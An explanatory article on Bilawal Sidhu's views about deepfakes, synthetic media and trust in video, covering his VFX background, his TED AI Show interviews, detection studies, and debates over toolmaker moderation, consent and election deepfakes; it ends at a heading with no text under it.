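# Bilawal Sidhu on deepfakes, synthetic media and trust in images

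## Who is Bilawal Sidhu, and what does visual-effects work bring to the subject?

Bilawal Sidhu is a visual-effects creator, a former Google product manager and the first host of The TED AI Show, a podcast from the conference organisation TED. Visual effects, or VFX, means adding to or altering filmed footage so that the result looks real. Sidhu has published such work online since 2016, so he approaches the problem of fake images as someone who makes them openly, for entertainment.

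Synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A digital avatar is a computer-generated likeness of a person that speaks a given script or converses. People in the field use these terms loosely. In *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes*, the image-forensics researcher Farid (2022) treats "deepfake" and "synthetic media" as synonyms and includes machine-written text. In The TED AI Show's *How AI digital doppelgängers could change the way we communicate* (2024), Sidhu imagines a guest sending "your deep fake" to an interview in their place, though this would be an avatar used with the guest's consent. The mix-up is understandable because much the same software can make both, and consent is often the only difference.

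### Two trades

According to Stackforce's *Bilawal Sidhu*, a copy of his professional profile, he became interested in computer graphics at age 11, when he began blending 3D objects into real footage. He studied computer science and business at the University of Southern California and worked at the consultancy Deloitte. He started his YouTube channel in 2016 to publish virtual-reality video, according to the channel description on Invidious, an alternative front end to YouTube. The channel later expanded to short films that mix visual effects, 3D graphics and AI, and he now has more than 1.6 million followers across all platforms.

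Sidhu worked at Google from 2017 to March 2023. He produced virtual-reality (VR) videos for YouTube, then managed products for VR cameras and for augmented reality (AR), which lays computer graphics over a live view of the world. In 2019 he moved to mapping, where he was product lead for photogrammetry, the technique of measuring real things from photographs. He later worked on Immersive View, which shows Google Maps users a photorealistic 3D model of a place. His team also shipped AI-powered visual-effects tools, according to *Blending reality & imagination using art + science*, a podcast page from the effects trade publication fxguide.

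Sidhu has worked in both mapping and visual effects, which few people who talk in public about deepfakes have done. The two fields use mostly the same geometry, but a map must show buildings that are really there, while an effects shot must keep viewers from noticing that a building isn't.

### Building a false shot by hand

Say the job is to put a flying saucer over an ordinary street. (Sidhu has talked about this sort of thing: Metavert's *Creative Technology and Generative AI with Bilawal Sidhu* (2023), an interview, has a chapter on UFOs and visual effects.) Before generative AI, an artist would go about it roughly like this:

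1. Build the object. The artist models the saucer in 3D software, or photographs a real prop from many angles. Photogrammetry software then finds the same points in several pictures and triangulates the shape.
2. Match the camera. Tracking software follows fixed points in the footage, such as window corners, and works out from their movement where the real camera stood in each frame. A virtual camera repeats the move. If the match is poor, the saucer slides against the buildings.
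3. Match the light. A common trick is to photograph a mirrored ball on the street, which reflects light arriving from every direction, and to light the model from that picture. Otherwise the highlights and shadows disagree with everything around them.
4. Render, meaning that the computer calculates what the virtual camera would see, frame by frame.
5. Composite. The artist layers the saucer into the footage, cuts masks so that lampposts pass in front of it, and adds the blur, grain and colour of the real camera.

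Farid says that building detailed scenes and rendering every frame limit the speed of the whole process. These steps also determine the cost, which for decades kept the best work inside studios. But there were cheaper forgeries, such as the Cottingley fairies, photographs of cardboard cutouts that fooled many people in Britain from 1917.

Each of those five steps can produce its own errors, and someone who has spent years fixing sliding objects and bad shadows learns to spot them in other people's work. In December 2024, Sidhu told Victor Riparbelli, chief executive of the avatar company Synthesia, that "coming from a VFX and CG background" he could still tell that Synthesia's avatars were avatars.

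### Learning appearance from examples

A generative model produces a scene without anyone building a street, placing a camera or setting a lamp. Developers train a neural network on a very large number of real images or clips, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until it can produce new images or clips that resemble the real ones.

Farid explains one way of doing this, the generative adversarial network. One half, the generator, starts from random pixels and produces a face. The other half, the discriminator, compares that face with a large set of real ones and feeds back any differences it detects. The generator then tries again, and the process repeats until the discriminator can no longer tell the generated face from a real one. Most newer video generators use diffusion instead. In training, the developers add noise to real clips and the network learns to remove it. To make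 a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by a written description.

A generative model makes a shadow fall to the left because shadows in similar footage tended to fall that way. The model may have learned a good deal about how light behaves, but no artist specified the light source, and nobody can open the file and move it. Farid described the trade-off in 2022 as slow, expensive training followed by quick image generation that takes little manual work but allows less fine control than computer graphics.

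Sidhu sorts deepfake videos of real people into three kinds. A lip-sync deepfake changes the mouth to fit new audio. A face swap replaces one person's face, from eyebrows to chin, with another's. In what he calls a puppet-master deepfake, one person's expressions and head movements drive a synthetic version of someone else's whole head. Full-body versions existed in 2022, with fairly obvious flaws. Lyu (2026), in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, reports that faces, voices and full-body performances improved in 2025 far beyond what many experts had expected, and warns that "looking harder at pixels" will no longer be enough, which makes a trained eye like Sidhu's less useful for spotting fakes.

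### The dome and the webcam

Sidhu illustrated the change in the Synthesia conversation. Riparbelli had explained that animators used to write instructions for how a face should move, muscle by muscle, and never got it quite right. Synthesia instead shows its model examples of people moving, and the model learns its own description, which might run to five billion parameters that no human could read. Sidhu compared this with Hollywood practice. For a digital double, an actor sits in a light stage, which he described as a dome "with a bunch of lights pointed at you", or does a Medusa scan, which records the face in a series of set expressions. Sidhu's product work at Google had included experiments in capturing whole performances in 3D, among them a light-stage project named The Relightables. When he asked what Synthesia needs from a customer, Riparbelli said three to four minutes of footage,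 which can be shot on a webcam or phone.

The contrast is sharper with a 2017 lip-sync system that Farid describes, which needed hours of authentic video of Barack Obama to make him appear to say things he hadn't said.

A studio dome scan still gives an effects team more than a webcam recording does, because it produces a 3D face that they can light from any side and film from any angle. The avatar of 2024 was much more limited. Riparbelli said "the input is the output": someone who recorded themselves at a desk on a webcam got an avatar at a desk on a webcam, though he said a version that could put the same person on a mountaintop was coming soon. The expensive capture has moved to Synthesia, which, as Sidhu pointed out in that exchange, records a great deal of its own training footage for its stock avatars. A model that has already learned from many people how heads and hands move needs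 the customer's few minutes of footage only to learn how that person moves. Riparbelli said a single photograph would be too little because it holds no information about movement, and Sidhu added that it might not even show the teeth.

Costs fall most for whoever comes last, because the company pays for the data and the training and the next customer pays almost nothing. Deepfakes have the same economics, so the comparison is useful even where it overstates what a webcam can do.

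### The tools as creative instruments

Sidhu's 2023 TED talk was a tour of techniques he was enjoying, rather than a warning about them. Video Highlight's *The AI-Powered Tools Supercharging Your Imagination*, a machine-made summary of the talk, lists photogrammetry first, then neural radiance fields, or NeRFs. A NeRF is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. Once it has been trained on ordinary photographs of a place, its outputs can be combined along the line of sight behind each pixel to show the place from positions where no photograph was taken.

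The talk then turns to tools that change what the camera captured. Inpainting fills a chosen part of a picture with something new that fits its surroundings. ControlNet, from researchers at Stanford, lets a user steer an image generator with a guide such as a depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene is. Given the depth from a 3D scan of a living room, the generator can redecorate the room while keeping the walls and furniture in place. The talk presents interior design as a practical use, and its other examples include gold surfaces on statues and reanimated cherry blossoms. It also covers Runway and Kaiber, which turn day to night in a few clicks, and Wonder Dynamics, whose software lets a person with a smartphone play a fantastical creature.

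The method combines a scan of a real place with freely invented imagery, and the scan gives the invented parts true perspective. It also handles most of the camera matching, the fussy second step in the saucer shot. Sidhu presented this as a gift to artists, and it is useful to them, but it would be equally useful to someone faking damage to a real building.

Sidhu has remained enthusiastic about these tools. On another podcast, *Building the Open Metaverse*, he advised creators to use AI to extend their skills, not to replace them. In May 2025 he told listeners of his own interview series, *Bilawal Sidhu Podcast*, that "the phone in your pocket is practically a visual effects studio". With Riparbelli, he called the promised ability to change backgrounds "virtual production democratized", then stopped himself before he got "carried away" and asked who owns an avatar once it exists. He often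 moves from delight in a tool to worry about it, and his warnings are easier to understand knowing that he wants the tools to spread.

### The TED AI Show

The show's first full episode came out on 21 May 2024 and its last on 21 January 2025. In TED's transcript of the last one, Sidhu counts 25 episodes. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The TED AI Show* lists 37 items, but one is a trailer and 11 are episodes or talks borrowed from other programmes, so his figure is right. Looking back over the season, the first subject he mentioned was deepfakes "challenging our sense of reality". Five episodes bear on whether people can trust what they see:

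- Sam Gregory, a human rights activist and technologist, opened the series on 21 May 2024 with a discussion of deepfakes and how to protect a shared sense of reality.
- Vittoria Elliott, a WIRED journalist who tracked the use of AI in that year's elections, came on 17 September.
- Scott Mann, founder of the film-dubbing company Flawless, talked on 1 October about software that lets Robert De Niro speak Spanish on screen, and about protecting artists' rights.
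- Justin Maier and Maxfield Hulker, founders of Civitai, a site where users share image-generation models, discussed the risks of open tools and the role of sexual content on 19 November.
- Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia appeared on 17 December.

As a host, Sidhu asks some questions only to draw guests out, and he readily agrees with them while they talk, so what he says during an interview may not be his own opinion. His more considered views tend to come at the end, after the guest has gone. For example, he suggests in these closing remarks that people's tolerance of bad video calls has prepared them for avatars, and that online media may soon carry a record of its provenance (its origin and editing history).

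### Interests and the public record

Sidhu invests in this industry and discloses it. He has been a scout for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz since February 2024, three months before the show began; scouts find young companies and back them on a firm's behalf. Stackforce lists his investments as an angel investor and scout, which include Pika Labs, which makes a video generator; Hedra, which animates talking characters; and Convai, which makes conversational characters for games. His clients include Netflix, NVIDIA and Adobe, which also works on provenance technology. On Intro's *Bilawal Sidhu*, a booking page for paid advice, a 15-minute call costs $500 and the topics include evaluating AI startups for investment.

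Sidhu's profile lists an investment in Convai, whose chief executive, Purnendu Mukherjee, was a guest on the podcast on 18 June 2024. The episode notes on My Podcast Data mention no investment, but the profile gives no date for it, so it may have come later. Sidhu does not name Synthesia, Flawless or Civitai among his investments, though he says some holdings are still unannounced. These interests give him a reason to speak favourably of generative video and much less reason to exaggerate its dangers, which makes his warnings slightly more credible.

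After the last episode Sidhu became a curator of technology talks for TED, and deepfakes are no longer his main subject. In 2025 his own podcast focused on Roblox, Google Earth and the design company Canva. Notes for The AI/XR Podcast (2025), where he was a guest that July, list the ethics of deepfakes as a topic. His newsletter had reached 105 issues by about June 2026, according to Reletter's *Map the World by Bilawal Sidhu*, and the five latest dealt with mapping, surveillance and military software. He opens one by pointing out that a stranger can locate you from a single photo, using the angle of the sunlight or a reflection in your sunglasses. Investigators use the same clues to check whether a picture was taken where its caption places it, so he has not left the subject entirely. But most of his public comments on deepfakes date from 2024, before the jump in quality that Lyu describes.

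## Why does Sidhu think people can no longer rely on what they see?

In July 2024, Sidhu said that one person can now make a convincing fake over a weekend. That December, he added that viewers have sat through so much bad video that a fake doesn't need to be very good. He did not go as far as saying either time that nobody can know what is real.

### The Miami mall video

Sidhu's best evidence is a video he made himself. Around New Year 2024, a rumour spread online that aliens were overrunning a mall in Miami. Sidhu spent a couple of hours making a clip of shadowy aliens invading it, and the clip drew 11 million views on TikTok in 24 hours. That July he told the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy, on the podcast Infinite Loops, that a clip like this would once have taken him about a week.

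In Metavert's *Artificial Intelligence Livestream* (2025), Sidhu said the clip had more than 30 million views and that he made it with the image generator Midjourney and the video generator Runway. If it had needed a week, he said, "I just wouldn't have made it". A rumour like this one lasts a few days, so an artist working by hand would probably have finished too late. Fast tools let someone illustrate a false story while people still care about it.

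O'Shaughnessy compared the clip with *The War of the Worlds*, Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, and Sidhu agreed that the play had caused "a bit of a mass panic". Historians now think newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic. View counts can also exaggerate how many people were fooled, because the clip's 30 million views include people who enjoyed it as a joke and shared it with friends.

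O'Shaughnessy then asked about "narrative collapse", the idea that once people can't tell deepfakes from real video, they will treat all truths as equal. Sidhu said he was worried but also optimistic. He said people already saw the world through their phones, and "shallow fakes", which are crude edits or real pictures with a false time or place attached, had been spreading on Facebook and WhatsApp well before generative AI. On whether truth would lose all meaning, he said, "I don't know. I don't think so."

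He was much surer about the pictures themselves. He said AI stills already "shatter the visual Turing test completely", meaning that a viewer can't tell them from photographs, and that video was "on the cusp". He advised people to stop inspecting the image and ask whether anyone else had filmed the same event. He had just watched people online do this after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, gathering enough evidence to discredit some misleading clips.

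### Gregory and the sixth finger

Sidhu had discussed the same worry two months earlier with Sam Gregory, his first guest on The TED AI Show, in the episode *Is AI destroying our sense of reality?* (2024). Gregory leads WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend their human rights. The episode notes begin with the question "Could you spot a deepfake?"

The alarm in the title comes from the host's prompt, and Gregory has spent years arguing against alarm. He told the Carnegie Council in 2024 that his group, WITNESS, adopted the slogan "Prepare, Don't Panic" in 2018 to push back against headlines about deepfakes disrupting society, when the technology could not yet do what the headlines claimed. People were already using the panic to discredit journalists.

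Sidhu thinks people can't keep relying on their eyes to spot fakes. Gregory (2023), in the TED talk *When AI can fake reality, who can you trust?*, said that "any tip you know now is already outdated". Deepfakes used not to blink, but now they do, and developers have largely fixed the six-fingered hands that also gave fakes away. Sidhu used the same example of extra fingers eight months later. Gregory found software unreliable too. An online detector correctly flagged the famous fake picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket, but it wrongly labelled an Easter bunny image he had generated for his children as human-made.

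Old tips for spotting fakes do sometimes work again. In TechRadar's *I've been watching Seedance 2.0 videos so you don't have to*, a reviewer describes a short film from February 2026 made with Seedance 2.0, a video generator from TikTok's owner ByteDance. Nobody in it blinks, and the skin looks "a bit plasticky". Flaws like these are still good evidence that a clip is fake, but viewers can no longer treat the absence of visible flaws as good evidence that a clip is real.

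### Calling real footage fake

Gregory is at least as concerned about what happens to genuine recordings. Once everyone knows that AI can fake a video, a person caught on a real one can say that AI made it. Legal scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend. In RMIT University's *The Repost #07* (2025), the law lecturer Nicole Shackleton gives crime, sexual harassment and racism as examples of what people might try to deny this way. The newsletter's real cases include Tesla's lawyers, who raised the possibility of deepfakes to walk back overblown claims by the company's chief executive.

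WITNESS coordinates a task force of forensic experts who examine suspect media. In the talk, Gregory described three audio clips that the task force had recently received, all of which people claimed were deepfakes.

- The clip from Sudan was real. Experts established this almost beyond doubt with an algorithm that had learned from more than a million examples of synthetic speech.
- The clip from West Africa defeated them, because it came from Twitter and had background noise.
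- The clip from India was leaked audio of a politician, who loudly insisted that AI had made all of it. The experts built a model of his voice from almost an hour of authentic samples and concluded that the recording was at least partly real.

Three cases that people chose to send to specialists can't show how common false denials are, but they do show that denying a recording can take much less work than checking it. The politician needed only a sentence to make his denial, while the experts needed an hour of his speech to test it. In the West African case, the denial stood because nobody could prove or disprove it. Gregory spoke of a world where people use AI to "plausibly deny things you want to ignore", and for that purpose a clip whose authenticity is unresolved works nearly as well as one proven fake.

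### "Good enough" video

Sidhu gave his second reason in his closing remarks to the December 2024 episode of The TED AI Show with Riparbelli, Synthesia's chief executive. People have "grown completely comfortable", he said, with grainy video calls, audio glitches and awkward delays. They therefore judge a face on a call against other calls rather than against faces they see in person. An avatar only has to meet that lower standard, so it can pass for a person well before it is perfect.

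Earlier in the conversation, Riparbelli pointed out that he and Sidhu were watching each other over a compressed feed, which is "not the most challenging thing to replicate" because viewers already expect it to break up. Sidhu added that people had "inadvertently paved the way" by putting up with bad video calls.

A grainy picture hides an avatar's unrealistic skin but not a badly timed nod, though a video call that keeps freezing might hide that too. Riparbelli scored a still frame of his avatars "very close to 10" out of 10 for realism and said the weakness was in movement. When people speak, their eyebrows and hands move in time with their words, and viewers notice when an avatar's don't. Riparbelli said many rival products looped a real recording of someone and changed the lips. Sidhu said his effects background still let him recognise an avatar, which fits with this because he was talking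 about finished videos, where no grain or freezing hides the mistakes.

Some evidence also suggests that people are less comfortable with glitches than Sidhu supposes. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Seeing Believing?* that video distortions and deepfake artefacts can both make a video less credible to viewers. This weakens the first step of his argument, but most of the argument still holds. A bad connection makes a real caller somewhat less credible too, so it puts an impostor at no special disadvantage.

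### The twelve-month forecasts

Sidhu asked Riparbelli how long it would be before talking to an avatar felt the same as talking to a person. Riparbelli thought that in 12 months it would probably be possible to simulate Zoom calls "at a pretty good fidelity". Sidhu then turned an earlier joke into a harder test, asking when Riparbelli could send his girlfriend a love letter from his avatar and have her believe it was him. "I think next year," Riparbelli said. Sidhu was sure he had interviewed the real Riparbelli, but thought that "in a year or two" even that might be open to debate.

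Synthesia has since announced version 3.0, with "video agents" that hold two-way conversations. LDV's *Building the Leading AI Video Communications Platform For Business*, a page from one of the company's investors, describes the result as "resembling a live conversation" and lists uses such as training staff and screening job candidates. That is roughly what Riparbelli promised for calls, though the description comes from a firm that profits if it's true. It falls well short of the love letter. Fooling a partner, who knows how you move and talk, is much harder than fooling a stranger. According to Riparbelli, almost all of Synthesia's customers tell viewers that the avatar is an avatar, so the product can succeed without fooling anyone.

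Sidhu's claim that this is "on the cusp" is easier to test with recorded video. When Google released Veo 3 in 2025, the technology analyst Carmi Levy told CTV News that "the usual tells" were "nowhere on display". That October, in Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025), the video creator Jeremy Carrasco estimated that 90% of people would miss a really good fake from OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro on first viewing, but he hadn't yet seen an undetectable one go viral.

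Those are impressions of the best clips. Farid, who runs experiments on how well people spot fakes, was a little more cautious. In December 2025 he told the radio station WBUR that people could no longer reliably tell real from fake in still images or voices, and that video was "a fast follow". Sidhu had also put stills before video 17 months earlier, and he was right about the order but probably early about video.

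By 2026 the tools had also reached beginners. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to CapCut, the editing app Sidhu had recommended to complete beginners in his O'Shaughnessy interview. The model ranked first or second in each category of one independent leaderboard. ByteDance warned of unstable detail, distorted audio and trouble keeping several people consistent. Viewers have more time to notice those faults in a long scene, and the film in which nobody blinks runs for five and a half minutes. Its maker produced it in a day for under $200.

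### Can viewers tell?

Studies differ on how well people can identify AI-generated video. *Seeing is no longer Believing* (2026), a project poster from Maastricht University, reports that 109 people who tried were right 52.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Age, political orientation and confidence didn't predict who did well. The fact-checking site Lenz summarises a study in which people judged about two-thirds of videos correctly but did no better than chance on stills. Detection programs fell to chance on the videos.

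The choice of clips may explain much of the gap. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) showed people short, silent clips online and found that how real a video seemed depended on its content and context as well as on the model that made it. A single figure for "human accuracy" is therefore an average over the clips used. Silent clips also leave out the voice and lip sync, which can expose a fake or make it more convincing.

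Percentages have another weakness, which is that they mix up skill with suspicion. Someone who calls everything fake will catch every fake. Psychologists separate the two with a score called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of fakes flagged) − z(share of real items flagged)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and lower percentages become negative. A person who flags real and fake items at the same rate scores zero, no matter how suspicious they are.

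*When Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Hemon-Hildgen and Kam, 2026) used this score for still images. People could pick out AI pictures with visible flaws. With highly realistic ones, d′ fell to about zero, and participants strongly tended to assume that a human had made the picture. The researchers propose that people first look for a flaw and, if they find none, assume the picture is human-made. The Maastricht group also found that people assume content is real by default.

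The people in these experiments were, if anything, too trusting, which doesn't fit well with the view that fakes have already destroyed trust. The Maastricht poster nevertheless lists growing distrust of "all media, real and fake" among its implications. A single survey can't establish that, and the claim seems at odds with the poster's own result.

### Does doubt spread to real video?

The best direct test is *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), an MIT Media Lab experiment with 100 people. One group first watched videos that the researchers clearly disclosed were AI-generated, while a control group watched human-made videos. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The group that had started with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic and less confidence in their own judgments. They also reported more "perceptual disruption"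 and felt less socially connected.

The result is interesting because participants came to doubt the real clips even though the AI clips were honestly labeled. But if the groups were equal in size, each had only 50 people, and an experiment that small can reliably detect only fairly large effects. It also measured doubt by asking people about it soon after a run of AI clips had given them good reason to wonder about the next one. Those answers don't show whether the doubt lasts until the following day.

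The eye-tracking study *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) supports the general idea. The researchers recorded where people looked while watching real and AI-generated clips, and concluded that viewing behaviour changes as soon as people know that a video *can* be fake. Some participants searched for errors of logic in the scene and concentrated their gaze on fewer places, which doesn't necessarily mean that they believed less of what they saw.

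The MIT result is consistent with people trusting what they see by default. A viewer who accepts nine in ten real clips, then only eight in ten after a session of AI video, has become more doubtful but still mostly assumes that what they see is real. On this evidence, Sidhu was right to worry about declining trust without claiming that it had collapsed.

### What suspicion costs

Riparbelli told Sidhu that people will come to "presume that everything is fiction" online and work backwards from there, and he thought this would be good.

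Suppose a viewer watches 1,000 clips, of which 50 (5%) are fake. The viewer is fairly good at telling them apart, flagging 60% of the fakes and 20% of the real clips. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, far above the zero that Hemon-Hildgen and Kam measured for realistic images. The viewer still flags 190 real clips and only 30 fakes, so 86% of the flagged clips are real.

The same viewer could become warier without getting any better at telling real clips from fakes. If they then flagged 35% of the real clips, they would catch about 76% of the fakes under the usual bell-curve model. The last row of the table is for someone with no skill who flags a fifth of all clips.

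| Invented viewer | Fakes flagged (of 50) | Real clips flagged (of 950) | Share of doubted clips that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sharp | 30 | 190 | 86% |
| Equally sharp, more suspicious | 38 | 333 | 90% |
| No ability to tell | 10 | 190 | 95% |

The extra suspicion catches eight more fakes and casts doubt on about 140 more real clips, which would help anyone hoping to dismiss a genuine recording. The clips a fairly sharp viewer doubts are more often fake than real only when fakes make up over a quarter of what they watch. A feed full of AI video may well pass that mark, and Riparbelli's rule would make more sense there. It would do the most harm where nearly everything is genuine, such as in a human rights group's archive of witness footage.

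Sidhu's advice to look for a second recording avoids this trade-off because it gives viewers new information instead of only telling them to be more skeptical. It works well for a shooting at a rally where hundreds of people have their phones out, but it doesn't help with a leaked audio clip or a private video call, where there may be only one recording or none.

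## Who should prevent misuse: toolmakers, platforms or viewers?

When viewers become more suspicious, they catch few extra fakes and trust real footage much less, so it would help if someone could stop a fake before it reaches them. On The TED AI Show, Sidhu noted that people had used Synthesia's avatars to spread misinformation, and asked Riparbelli how far those incidents had pushed the company to restrict the avatars. Riparbelli said Synthesia moderates its customers' content before they can share it.

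### Synthesia's rules

Riparbelli said Synthesia has followed three principles since he co-founded it in 2017: consent, control and collaboration. Consent means that it never makes an avatar of anyone without their explicit permission. That rules out joke videos of celebrities, and he admitted that the company loses some free publicity as a result. Control means that software and staff moderate content, with tight limits on some kinds. He didn't explain collaboration.

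The consent rule protects people who never agreed to become an avatar. It does much less for the actors behind Synthesia's stock avatars, who agree to be filmed but don't approve every script. In early 2023 the research firm Graphika reported that Synthesia avatars were presenting the news on "Wolf News", an invented channel that pushed pro-Chinese messages. Preventing that would have required checking the scripts.

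Checking scripts is hard too. Riparbelli described a case, without naming anyone, in which a customer made a video on a divisive subject and a big newspaper apparently took it for propaganda. Synthesia's staff checked the claims and found nothing false. Riparbelli conceded that the framing may have been meant to lead viewers to a conclusion, but said that all communication does this. Synthesia then banned news and current affairs for at least some customers (TED's transcript is garbled where he explains which ones).

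A ban on a whole subject is easy to enforce because no moderator has to decide whether a video is true or fair. But the ban also shut out NGOs and citizen journalists who, Riparbelli said, had been making great content, which he called "a shame". Some of them may have especially needed avatars. In August 2024, Venezuelan journalists began presenting the news through AI avatars made with other tools, so that the police couldn't identify the people behind the reports.

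Sidhu called Riparbelli's stance "indeed more restrictive" than usual. He said most makers of creative tools were "punting this to the point of distribution", meaning that they expect social media platforms to police misuse. "Punting" sounds mildly disapproving, but he didn't say that Synthesia was right. Soon afterwards he raised a possible drawback of tight restrictions, asking Riparbelli whether they would stop an avatar from ever seeming fully human. He had noticed this with ChatGPT's voice mode, where the limits "pop the illusion".

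Riparbelli agreed, and expected the industry to loosen such limits because so many people want to talk to lifelike machines. Synthesia sells mostly to companies that make training and marketing videos, so it loses little business by refusing political content or virtual girlfriends. A company that sells entertainment to the public would lose much more, so there is reason to doubt that others will copy Synthesia voluntarily.

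### The comparison with Word

Riparbelli also gave a strong argument against his own policy, which is that society has always held distributors responsible rather than toolmakers. Nobody blames Microsoft when a school shooter writes a manifesto in Word, he said, and most people would find it very strange if PowerPoint blocked a slide about something horrible. He still thought toolmakers should be extra careful while the technology is new, though he said people might see this differently in 10 or 15 years.

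The comparison with Word is weaker than it looks, because avatar software supplies a face and a voice that viewers may recognise and trust, whereas Word adds nothing to a manifesto's power to convince. Synthesia can also read each script before making the video, since it produces videos on its own computers. Microsoft would have to spy on people's private documents to check what they write in Word on a home computer.

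Some image generators, however, do run on home computers.

### Civitai and open models

Four weeks before the Riparbelli episode, Sidhu interviewed Justin Maier and Maxfield Hulker of Civitai, a site for sharing open image models, whose files anyone can download, run and modify. According to the notes for The TED AI Show's *Building an AI creator community* (2024), the three discussed the risks of open-source development and the need for boundaries to keep users safe, and acknowledged how much sexual content had done to advance these tools.

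According to the encyclopedia article *Civitai*, the site grew from 100,000 registered users in January 2023 to 3 million that November, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested. Sidhu became a scout for the same firm three months later. The episode notes don't mention this connection. It doesn't show that he went easy on his guests, but it is a more direct conflict of interest than any in the Synthesia interview.

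Civitai also had a generator that ran on rented servers, where OctoML, the company that supplied the computing, could see what users were making. 404 Media's *a16z Funded AI Platform Generated Images*, a podcast about the outlet's own investigation, reports that OctoML staff had discussed in internal chats images that "could be categorized as child pornography". This supports moderation by toolmakers, since OctoML could find the problem and act on it before the images reached any social network.

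Nobody can monitor how people use a model once they have downloaded it. The most relevant files here are small add-ons called LoRAs, which teach a general image model to draw a particular subject, such as one person's face. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models built to imitate identifiable people, most of them hosted on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. Making such a model can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Civitai's rules at the time allowed models of real people but banned sexual images of them, and it could enforce that ban only on its own site.

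Defenders of open models can reply that people faked nude photographs long before AI. In TWIML AI's *Assessing the Risks of Open AI Models with Sayash Kapoor*, the Princeton researcher discusses a framework for assessing how much risk open models add to what people could already do. He applies it to biological weapons and to non-consensual intimate images, and the added risk is much easier to see with the images. Each convincing fake used to take skill and time, but a LoRA lets an unskilled person make hundreds in an evening. Harassers benefit from the same speed that let Sidhu make his alien clip in a couple of hours.

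In May 2025, Civitai banned all models and images of identifiable real people, including harmless ones. It cited new laws and pressure from payment companies, and its card processor cut it off that month. The ban made such models harder to find, but it didn't remove copies people had already downloaded, and users copied thousands of the models to another site. A site that hosts models can therefore do a lot if it acts early, but Civitai acted two and a half years after it opened, when its income was at risk.

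### Who agrees to a changed performance?

Film dubbing is a better case for control by toolmakers. Freethink's *AI dubbing can make actors appear to speak any language* explains that voice actors normally record the translated dialogue in a booth, and the lips on screen no longer match the words. Translators sometimes also have to change the script because a line takes longer to say in one language than in another. The director Scott Mann remembers being devastated by a dubbed version of his film *Heist*, and he founded Flawless to fix the problem. Its software changes the actor's mouth movements on screen to fit the new words.

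AI dubbing differs from a lip-sync deepfake only in that the actor consents. The notes for The TED AI Show's *How AI will transform dubbing in Hollywood* list "what we need to protect artists' rights" as a topic, but they don't include Mann's answer or Sidhu's. Hollywood's actors had already negotiated partial protection in the contract that ended their 2023 strike. It requires studios to get consent for many digital changes to a performance, but the union accepted an exception for adjusting an actor's lips to a foreign language, treating this as an improved form of ordinary dubbing.

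Voice actors have more to worry about. Fortune (2021) interviewed Massimo Rossi, the Italian voice of Sean Penn and Tom Hanks, who described searching for words that were faithful to the screenplay and matched the mouth on screen. Software that alters the mouth to fit the dialogue makes that skill less valuable, though it also lets the translator choose the most natural line. If a studio also clones the original actor's voice, it no longer needs Rossi, and a rule about consent for the face on screen does not protect him.

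Sidhu takes a clearer position on likeness than on moderation. He told Riparbelli he would love to delegate work to an avatar of his own, then asked who would own it and whether he could license it. Riparbelli said the customer owns it "a hundred percent" and can have it deleted. He was also considering a marketplace where a celebrity might earn $1 each time a shop's customer received a thank-you video from the celebrity's avatar. Sidhu called this "exciting indeed" but didn't ask who would approve the messages. A celebrity who licenses their face to 500 small shops, Riparbelli's own example, can't read every script, so they would depend on Synthesia's moderators, as its stock actors do.

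Before a company alters footage to make Robert De Niro speak Spanish, it can ask for the contract showing that he agreed, but platforms and viewers can't tell from the resulting clip whether he did.

### Elections

A consent check is also useful in politics, where a ban on the whole subject does more harm. The TED AI Show's *Humanity’s first AI election*, with the WIRED journalist Vittoria Elliott, covered 2024, when more than 50 countries held elections. According to its notes, the episode covers "the good, the bad, and the downright bizarre", from deepfakes to bots that read thousands of documents to make policy decisions. Much of that year's political AI was not meant to fool anyone.

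In one Pakistani election campaign, former prime minister Imran Khan both used AI and was impersonated with it. GZERO's *Deepfakes and dissent* recounts how he used AI to rally his voters from prison. Around the same election, a deepfake of Khan announced that his party was boycotting the vote, according to *Deepfakes in an election year* (Ong, 2024). A voter would have had trouble telling the authorised Khan from the false one by looking or listening. A toolmaker that asked for proof of Khan's consent could have distinguished them, while one that banned all political content would also have blocked the jailed opposition leader's own messages.

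In Indonesia's best-known example, from January 2024, a Golkar party politician posted a video of Suharto, the dictator who ruled the country for 32 years and died in 2008, urging people to vote for the party's candidates. DailyAI's *Indonesian dictator resurrected by AI for election propaganda* quotes a statement that came with it: "This video was made using AI technology". Ong reports 4.7 million views on X alone. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* describes an argument over whether campaigns should do this at all, even openly. Synthesia's rule would have stopped the video despite the disclosure, because a dead man can't consent.

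The election commission took a hands-off approach to AI in campaigning and, in the words of RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, left voters "to their own devices". Most people coped with the Suharto speech, but Fulcrum's *Election integrity in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that 14.5% of survey respondents thought it was authentic. This was an easy case, because Suharto had been dead for 16 years. The speech was probably not meant to deceive, and some of these respondents may have taken it for an old recording or seen a copy without the statement.

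The fake Joe Biden phone call that told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's presidential primary was much harder for recipients to check, because someone who answers the phone at home can't look for a second recording or read the comments. US regulators fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million, and the phone company that carried it paid $1 million. A state jury later acquitted the consultant of criminal charges. As the distributor, the phone company was in the best position to help, since carriers are supposed to verify who is calling.

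### Fake doctors and the 48-hour rule

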